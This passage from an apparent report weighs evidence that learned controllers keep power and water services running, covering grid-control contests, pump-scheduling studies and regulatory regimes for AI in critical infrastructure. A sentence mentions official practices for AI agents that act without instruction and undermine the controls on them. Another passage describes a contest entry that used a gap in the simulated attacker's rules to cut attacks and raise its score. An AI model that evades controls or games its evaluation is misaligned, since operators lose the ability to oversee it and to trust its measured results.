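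The winner, a team from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 59.26. Every entrant failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks, nearly all in winter, when demand was high. It is unclear whether any controller could have completed them, so the failures may reflect the limits of the grid rather than those of the software.

Other results gave little support for relying on learning alone. In a second track, which tested adaptation to unfamiliar mixes of energy sources, a simple rule-based program came second with 49.32 points, against the winner's 51.06. The learning-based programs among the top ten also checked possible actions in a simulator before choosing one. One team scored ten points lower on the hidden test than on the practice data, which suggests that it had fitted its program too closely to the practice weeks.

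*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compares entrants from this contest with a leading program from an earlier one that had no opponent. The earlier program's score fell sharply under attack, while the newer programs scored only slightly lower with attacks than without. Training against an opponent may explain the difference, though the teams also differed in other ways.

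The 2026 edition of the contest had a larger test, with 208 hidden weeks on a grid of 186 lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of them, or 91 per cent. The contest schedules an attack about every 32 hours in each of three regions, so the 9 per cent failure rate, equivalent to almost five collapses a year, is not a forecast of real blackouts.

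Part of that success came from a gap in the rules. The simulated attacker cancels its attack on a region if any line it can target there is already disconnected, so the team kept one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 further runs by the team, this tactic cut attacks from 2,378 to 62. A real attacker could choose another line and would find a grid with less spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose all this and warn that the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack.

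The controller's lower score is better evidence of resilience. When it stopped opening those lines, it faced about three attacks a week and still completed 679 of the 764 runs, compared with 706 when it opened them. A controller that did nothing completed 152 runs.

The contest also shows that a single score is weak evidence of resilience. The same controller completed five more weeks in the final test than in the earlier validation phase, yet its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39, and the team has not found out why.

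This is also not strong evidence for learned control. The final controller relied on optimisation and short simulations because the learned parts the team tried brought no detectable improvement. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning was not sufficient without rules based on knowledge of the grid.

Many studies use far fewer tests. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) evaluates its controller on five unseen weeks per grid. Under the failure-free testing rule, even five successes out of five support only a claim that a controller would complete at least 55 per cent of such weeks.

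### Water controllers and real equipment

A study of pump scheduling shows how much depends on spare capacity. In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 days of pumping in Randers, a Danish town of about 64,000 people. Their controller, which does not use machine learning, plans 24 hours ahead and allows for every error within stated limits. They counted a violation when a tank went above its maximum level or below half full.

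| Errors included | Random errors | Difficult errors | Worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tank model only | 0 violations | 0 violations | 0 violations |
| In the tank model and the demand forecast | 0 violations | 17 violations | 2,068 violations |

In the worst case with model errors only, controllers that just kept a fixed safety margin had over 2,000 violations, so better planning helped. Adding forecast errors of up to 10 per cent of maximum demand used up the pumps' spare capacity, and every method failed because the pumps could not deliver enough water.

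The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear because Ürkmez and colleagues drew the test errors from the same set that the controller was designed to withstand. They also simulated the tanks with the same simplified equations that the controller uses to plan. The test confirms that the method works as derived, but it cannot reveal an error in the simplified equations.

Ürkmez, Dursunoglu, Krame Kadurha and their colleagues all worked entirely in simulation. Tests of learned controllers on real water equipment are older and much smaller. In *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023), researchers trained a controller on many simulated versions of a pair of laboratory tanks, varying the hole sizes and pump strengths, and then ran it on the real pair. They also opened an outlet to create a leak that was absent from the simulation.

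*Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) describes how a similar rig differed from its simulation. The real upper tank could overflow, with some of the water landing in the lower one, and the sensors produced noisy voltages instead of exact levels. A town's network is much larger than two small tanks, so it can surely differ from its model in such ways too.

The cooling-system and chemical-plant trials described earlier used full-size equipment, but they mainly measured savings and routine control. None of this work shows how a learned controller at a working utility responds to a planned set of faults and attacks.

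### An evidence table for the pumping claim

The company could combine these methods as follows. Both the programme and the site are hypothetical. The last column lists what each item depends on. If a dependency is faulty, every item that shares it could be wrong.

| Evidence | What it supports | Real equipment? | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the controller's commands | The tank holds at least 3,000 when a fault begins | No | Water-balance model, demand records, level sensor |
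| Twelve months of tank-level logs | The same | Yes | Level sensor |
| 7,920 simulated pairs of disturbances | The reserve stays intact and the tank refills within 12 hours | No | Water-balance model, demand records |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests of the monitor and relay | Detection within 5 minutes | Partly | Water-balance model, demand records |
| 299 unannounced backup starts | 1,200 cubic metres an hour within 15 minutes | Yes | Flow meter |
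| Live drills at the peak with a full tank | The whole sequence works | Yes | Level sensor, flow meter |
| Seven-day trial | The site can run on the backup for a week | Yes | Level sensor, flow meter |
| One month of shadow operation | The controller's commands are sensible on live data | Partly | Level sensor |

Suppose the tank has a leak of 50 cubic metres an hour that the water-balance model leaves out. The model predicts that the site will recover 11 hours after a fault at the start of the peak. With the leak, recovery takes almost 15 hours, which exceeds the promised 12. All 7,920 simulations would miss this because they all leave out the leak. After 11 hours of a live drill, the tank would hold 550 cubic metres less than the model predicts.

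The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of how much a shared source of error weakens combined evidence. If two independent items of evidence each have a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, both mislead 1 per cent of the time. If half of each item's chance comes from a simulator they share, both mislead about 5 per cent of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such evidence misleads.

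The level sensor appears in five of the eight rows. If a technician measured the water with a dipstick during each drill, the most realistic test would no longer depend on the sensor, at almost no cost. The demand records are harder to replace, and the company can only keep comparing them with current demand.

### The surprise objection

Every test in the table starts from a disturbance that somebody imagined. If resilience means what Woods calls graceful extensibility, past tests cannot measure it, because an event on the test list is no longer a surprise. Sharma and Pursiainen make a related argument that AI copes with variation that statistics can represent, but that in some crises cause and effect become clear only afterwards, and other crises remain unintelligible even then. They do not expect more advanced technology to change this.

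Engineers can reply that spare margin helps whatever the cause of a failure. At average demand, every extra 1,000 cubic metres in the tank gives the company another hour to respond. The Randers results support this, since capacity decided the outcome once the errors were large enough.

A recovery test can also start from a bad state instead of a particular fault. With the fire service's agreement, the company could draw the tank down to 1,400 cubic metres after the peak and time how long the backup takes to refill it, which should be eight hours. A successful refill would be evidence that the site can recover from any event that leaves it in that state with its equipment working.

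The third reply is to limit the claim to stated effects and durations, as the pumping claim does.

These replies answer much of the objection, because many surprising causes have familiar effects. They fail when the surprise destroys the margin, as when a chemical gets into the tank and makes the 6,000 cubic metres of stored water a hazard. The level sensor still reads full, the backup keeps pumping, and the resilience curve stays at 100 per cent until somebody tests the water. Limiting the claim keeps it accurate in such cases but doesn't protect the people who drink the water.

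Protection then depends on whether staff can recognise the problem, shut off a supply even though every instrument shows it is healthy, and find water elsewhere. Outsiders could design unannounced exercises around events missing from the company's list and record how long each step took. The results would be evidence about the people and their arrangements with neighbours, but would not give the probability that the company will cope with the next surprise. The company can therefore defend a claim of resilience to stated effects, with stated margins. It should report its capacity to handle surprises separately, by describing what it has practised and what it holds in reserve.

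## What do regulators and standards bodies accept?

Evidence that satisfies the pumping company's own engineers may still have to satisfy a regulator, an insurer or a large customer. There is no generally accepted pass mark for a learned controller in an essential service. Authorities use three main approaches. They can limit what the autonomous part may do so that less depends on it, prescribe requirements and check that a product meets them, or ask the operator for a reasoned case and have an assessor judge it. Most regimes mix these approaches, but each approach places the burden of proof differently and misses different failures.

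### Limiting what the software may do

Nine agencies from seven countries took the first approach in December 2025, in the joint guidance on AI in OT that CISA co-wrote. They advise operators to consider established technology before AI, and to "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop. They cite safety and delay, because an AI system may be too slow for the process, and when it acts directly on equipment, a problem can grow before anyone notices. They add that large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

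The agencies want to limit active control by AI in OT, but they don't forbid it. Their examples of AI in OT include small trained models inside local controllers that balance loads or maintain a known safe state. But they don't specify which control tasks are acceptable or for how long. At the pumping site, nobody can approve 72,000 commands a day. A summary by the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) mentions human involvement only in critical decisions. This suggests a workable reading in which a person would approve each new model and each return from the backup, and the learned controller would set pump speeds by itself while the tank holds more than 3,000 cubic metres. A stricter reader could object that setting pump speeds is exactly the active control that the agencies want to limit.

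The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. The pumping site's relay applies a safety threshold. A performance threshold might withdraw the controller if it used more electricity over a month than the fixed rules would have. However, the guidance gives no values for these thresholds and no method for choosing them. A company that set its relay at 2,000 cubic metres would be following this advice, but if the relay switched at the start of the peak, the tank would still fall to 500 cubic metres, half the fire reserve.

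The guidance is also vague about what takes over. It accepts a return to either traditional automation or manual control, although the two can be sustained for very different lengths of time. Only 15 per cent of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, as the blog The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The figure is third-hand, because the blog took it from an industry coalition's report, and it reflects what respondents believed rather than what a drill had shown. Still, it is a reason to ask operators that name manual control as their fallback how long they have actually run that way.

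The agencies recommend testing in three stages. Operators begin on test equipment, where crude simulations let them repeat tests quickly. They then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop. They continue in the working plant only after "sufficient" testing on those systems. The order is sensible, but the agencies do not define "sufficient". The pumping company would have to set that figure itself, such as the 299 failure-free starts that support a failure rate of 1 in 100 for its backup.

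Under this approach, the operator needs grounds for believing that the AI cannot get around its limits and that the fallback works, but nobody has to prove that the AI is good at its job. The guidance's disclaimer makes every action under it voluntary, so an operator breaks no rule by ignoring it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that the adoption of AI in American infrastructure is moving faster than the safeguards. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want resilience measures now because they expect changes to become much more expensive once utilities have built AI into their operations.

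### Official advice on AI agents

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own steps towards a goal and uses other programs to carry them out. On 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026), six agencies from five countries issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Agents should gain autonomy in phases and lose it after failures.

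This document is for office IT and refers readers to the December document for OT. Together, the two documents leave little room for agents in a control loop. An agent could draft a maintenance schedule for the pumping company, but running a town's pumps is not a low-risk task.

The agencies recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a human reviewer, which would be dangerous at a waterworks. If a faulty weather feed led the learned controllers at all 50 sites to stop, two operators could restart only 14 sites in time, as the earlier example showed. In the same document, the agencies also recommend graceful degradation, in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail. That is much closer to what a water supply needs, but the agencies don't explain how to choose between the two.

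Later advice has kept much the same emphasis. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, this time for agents in cyber defence. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They are for companies that train and evaluate the most advanced models, so they add little for a utility that has already installed such a model.

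### What functional-safety standards allow

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a relay that must trip at the right level. Its standards mostly follow the second route. A supplier works out which integrity level a safety function needs and applies the techniques prescribed for that integrity level.

The 2010 edition of the general standard, IEC 61508, lists only one use of AI, fault correction, and marks it "not recommended" at every integrity level above the lowest. A supplier can depart from such a recommendation but has to justify doing so.

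IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants, makes it easier to use unproven controllers because it separates the ordinary control system from the safety system. The ordinary controller need not meet the safety standard, but if it doesn't, the plant's designers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. Separate equipment must provide any further protection the plant needs. In effect, the standard limits the controller's authority and prescribes requirements for everything that enforces the limit.

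If the learned controller at the pumping site fails once in 12,000 hours, it makes a demand on the relay and backup 0.73 times a year. If the company accepts using the fire reserve once in 100 years at each site, the protection may fail on at most 1 demand in 73, which is in the SIL 1 range. If the backup fails on 1 demand in 100, that leaves about 1 in 270 for the relay and the level sensor together. The company needs no further evidence about the learned controller, however unusual its methods, but it does need to keep the controller separate from the relay and check that retraining has not made it fail much more often.

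This leaves open what happens when a learned component performs the safety function itself. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, addressed that in a January 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The report classifies AI by how it is used, ranging from AI that makes decisions within the safety function to AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect that function. It also classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, can cover it with extra methods, or cannot cover it by any known method. The pumping site's controller falls between the extremes of the first scale because it performs no safety function but affects how often the relay has to act.

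A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC began a successor, TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. It was still a draft in 2025. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and suppliers have to follow either one only if a law or contract says so. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners observed that international AI standards were mostly suited to IT, and that AI systems might not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. A supplier who offers a "certified" learned safety function should therefore be able to name the standard, the edition and the exact part of the product that the certificate covers.

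These standards put the burden of proof on the supplier or the plant's designers, but they also specify what counts as proof. That makes approval more predictable and lets a small company use knowledge it could not have produced itself. But a product can meet every requirement and still fail in a way the standard's writers did not foresee, as in the 737 MAX accidents. Safety standards also leave a gap for essential services, because they cover a loss of water only if the company has listed that loss as a hazard. The company would probably list the loss of water reserved for firefighting, but it might not list the loss of supply to an ordinary house.

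### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main binding law in this area that applies specifically to AI. It classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name.

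A pump controller may or may not be a safety component. The Act's preamble describes these components as protecting the infrastructure, or people and property, without being necessary for the system to function, and gives a water pressure monitor as an example. A controller that sets the pump speeds doesn't fit that description. But the 2024 text also defines a safety component as one whose failure endangers health, safety or property, which could include the controller. The better the company's backup works, though, the harder it is to argue that a failure of the learned controller endangers anyone. The company needs legal advice before it buys, because whether most of the following duties apply depends on the controller's classification.

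The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, which includes being as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both inside the system and in its surroundings. The Act mentions redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve this, but it does not make a backup compulsory or set a minimum service level or recovery time. A provider could therefore argue that a system without a backup is robust, but would have to show that the system is "as resilient as possible".

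The Act also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The 2024 text mentions a stop button, or a similar procedure, that halts the system in a safe state. At the pumping site, a halt is safe only if the backup then starts and the tank holds enough water. The deployer, the company that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Some operators at Yokkaichi were unsure whether they had that authority, although they did.

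For critical infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own product, and no outside body has to examine it before it goes on the market. The provider must keep technical documentation that the authorities can inspect. If it follows an officially recognised European standard, it gains a presumption of conformity, so in practice an authority that doubts the product has to find the fault. Self-assessment is cheaper than outside assessment and may be reasonable for a simple pressure monitor, but it is a weak safeguard for a learned controller because the provider is prone to confirmation bias.

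Retraining a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment if it changes the system substantially. But if the system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This makes regular updates practical, but the count of failure-free hours still restarts with each new model, even when no new assessment is required.

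The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law. A system in service before the relevant date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a controller installed in 2026 could run for years without having to meet them.

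### The reasoned case in nuclear regulation

Britain's nuclear industry is one of the clearest examples of the third route. From the first design onward, the operator of a nuclear site must produce a safety case and reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which roughly means until further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can withhold permission if it finds the case unconvincing. If an accident leads to a prosecution under British safety law, the burden is also on the operator to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

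Under ONR's published principles, inspectors assessing safety systems that depend on software look for good practice throughout development and, separately, for independent checks of the finished product. Where a common-cause failure could disable a system, ONR generally does not accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands, which it regards as about the best that data and analysis can support for a simple system. Under that limit, an operator could not justify a lower figure for two identical relays at the pumping site by multiplying their individual failure rates.

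In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets no new requirements. It bases the level of scrutiny for an AI system on the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy. The regulators recommend using established engineering principles wherever possible, such as keeping the AI separate from safety functions and providing other means of protection. Under this approach, a tool that searches maintenance records would need a modest case, while an autonomous controller of reactor cooling would need a very strong one. The regulators give no example of an argument strong enough for such a controller.

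An October 2024 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked for places where existing rules might not fit AI. It found that some guides assume a person will carry out an action. This is a useful warning for other sectors, because the text may never state this assumption as a requirement. A waterworks manual that says "check the tank level before restarting" has the same problem if nobody is on site.

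The reasoned case suits new technology better than a checklist does, because the operator has to address the hazards of its own design. But it depends heavily on the assessor. ONR's inspectors examine only samples of a case, and an assessor who knows little about machine learning may choose the wrong ones. The approach is also expensive. A nuclear operator can spend years on a case for a single modification, whereas the water company has 50 small sites and a new model every month. The company could write one case for the design and a short supplement for each site, but it would probably have to retrain its model less often.

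### Type approval for automated vehicles

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, combines prescribed requirements for fully automated vehicles with a reasoned case for their safety. The requirements cover, for example, how the vehicle responds to other road users and how it reaches a minimal risk condition. After stopping in that condition, the vehicle may leave only once its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. The manufacturer must also present its safety analysis and show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and has the vehicle tested.

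The regulation suggests one death in 10 million hours of operation as an acceptable risk, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the failure-free testing rule, supporting that figure at 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would need more than four and a half years to do this. Manufacturers therefore cannot show by road testing before approval that they meet the figure, and have to rely largely on simulation, test-track results and argument. The regulation originally allowed approval only for small series, which limited the harm while experience accumulated.

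The manufacturer bears the burden of proof here, as a nuclear operator does, but the prescribed tests let the authority check some of the evidence itself. The main gap for resilience is that approval covers a type of vehicle, not a fleet whose cars may all need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. California's 2026 rules on response times and fleet size partly address this gap.

### What NIST and the electricity industry are preparing

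NIST is developing guidance that could connect these approaches. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary method for managing AI risks in any industry, and NIST adapts it to particular uses through documents called profiles. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure in April. The profile is meant to cover deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. One example in the note is an optimisation system that loses performance gradually in bad conditions and alerts its supervisors. The profile is also meant to help operators explain their requirements to suppliers.

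So far, these are only intentions. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed only the concept note, and NIST was also revising the parent framework. The concept note gives no thresholds and does not explain how to reconcile graceful degradation with fail-safe operation when the safe state is a stop. An operator can use it as a list of topics to raise with a supplier, but cannot claim to comply with it.

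The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, has a more concrete plan. Its *SAFERai.power* project is to provide templates for the evidence a utility should hold before it deploys AI. The central document, the AI System Risk File, records the system's purpose, the origin of its data, its limits, its test results, the conditions of its use, and the events that should trigger a new assessment. EPRI also plans protocols for testing fallback behaviour and monitoring drift.

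Its most useful idea is to separate the provider's evidence from the deployer's. The provider can show what a given version of its product does and where its limits are, but only the deployer, here the utility, can show who has access to the product, how it is connected and whether staff know how to use it. In the earlier example of a relay wrongly set to 2,200 cubic metres, the error would appear in the water company's file, if it had kept one, and not in the provider's.

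EPRI distinguishes four levels of autonomy: advice, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards are to be stronger when the possible consequences are more serious and when the system has more authority to change settings. Version 1.0, with templates for safety and reliability cases, is due 13 to 18 months into the project, and the complete set of open-source tools is due in 2028.

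T&D World reports that more than 25 organisations have joined as founding members. They include the grid operators PJM and MISO, several large utilities, Microsoft, NVIDIA, and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. This mix may produce templates that people use, but it also means companies that sell or buy AI help decide what evidence is enough. EPRI says members who pay higher fees do not get more influence, but every member pays, and most would benefit from easier deployment. NERC's membership does not commit it to accept a completed file as proof of compliance.

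### Who asks for evidence of continued service

Most of these documents mention continuity, but few require anyone to demonstrate it.

| Document | Status | Provisions on continued service |
|---|---|---|
| Joint OT guidance | Voluntary | AI should fail without disrupting critical operations, but the guidance sets no standard of proof |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties for critical infrastructure from December 2027 | Resilience to faults, with backup plans as an option |
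| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Binding only through law or contract | None, unless the company treats loss of service as a hazard |
| British nuclear safety case | Binding | Cooling and other safety functions must continue, but electricity supply need not |
| EU approval of automated vehicles | Binding | A safe stop, but no duty to keep transport running |
| NIST profile | Voluntary, at concept stage in June 2026 | Graceful degradation is a planned topic |
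| SAFERai.power | Voluntary, in development | Service continuity is one of the stated concerns, and a reliability case template is planned |

The strongest demand comes from the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities, which is not specifically about AI. It requires organisations that governments designate as critical to take measures to withstand incidents, recover from them and resume service. Authorities can inspect these organisations and require evidence that the measures work, including the results of an independent audit. A designated water company could present its backup trials, live drills and refill times as evidence. But the directive does not specify what an auditor should check in a learned controller.

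The two EU laws also set different thresholds for reporting incidents. Under the AI Act, disrupting critical infrastructure is enough to require a report only if the disruption is serious and irreversible, and the report is then due within two days. If a faulty update cut off a town's water for six hours, the disruption might not qualify unless it also harmed someone. The directive on critical entities requires a designated company to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident that significantly disrupts its service, or could do so, even if the service recovers. An authority that supervises AI could therefore miss the failures that would show how resilient learned controllers are, while the authority for critical entities receives the reports but may not find out that a learned controller was involved.
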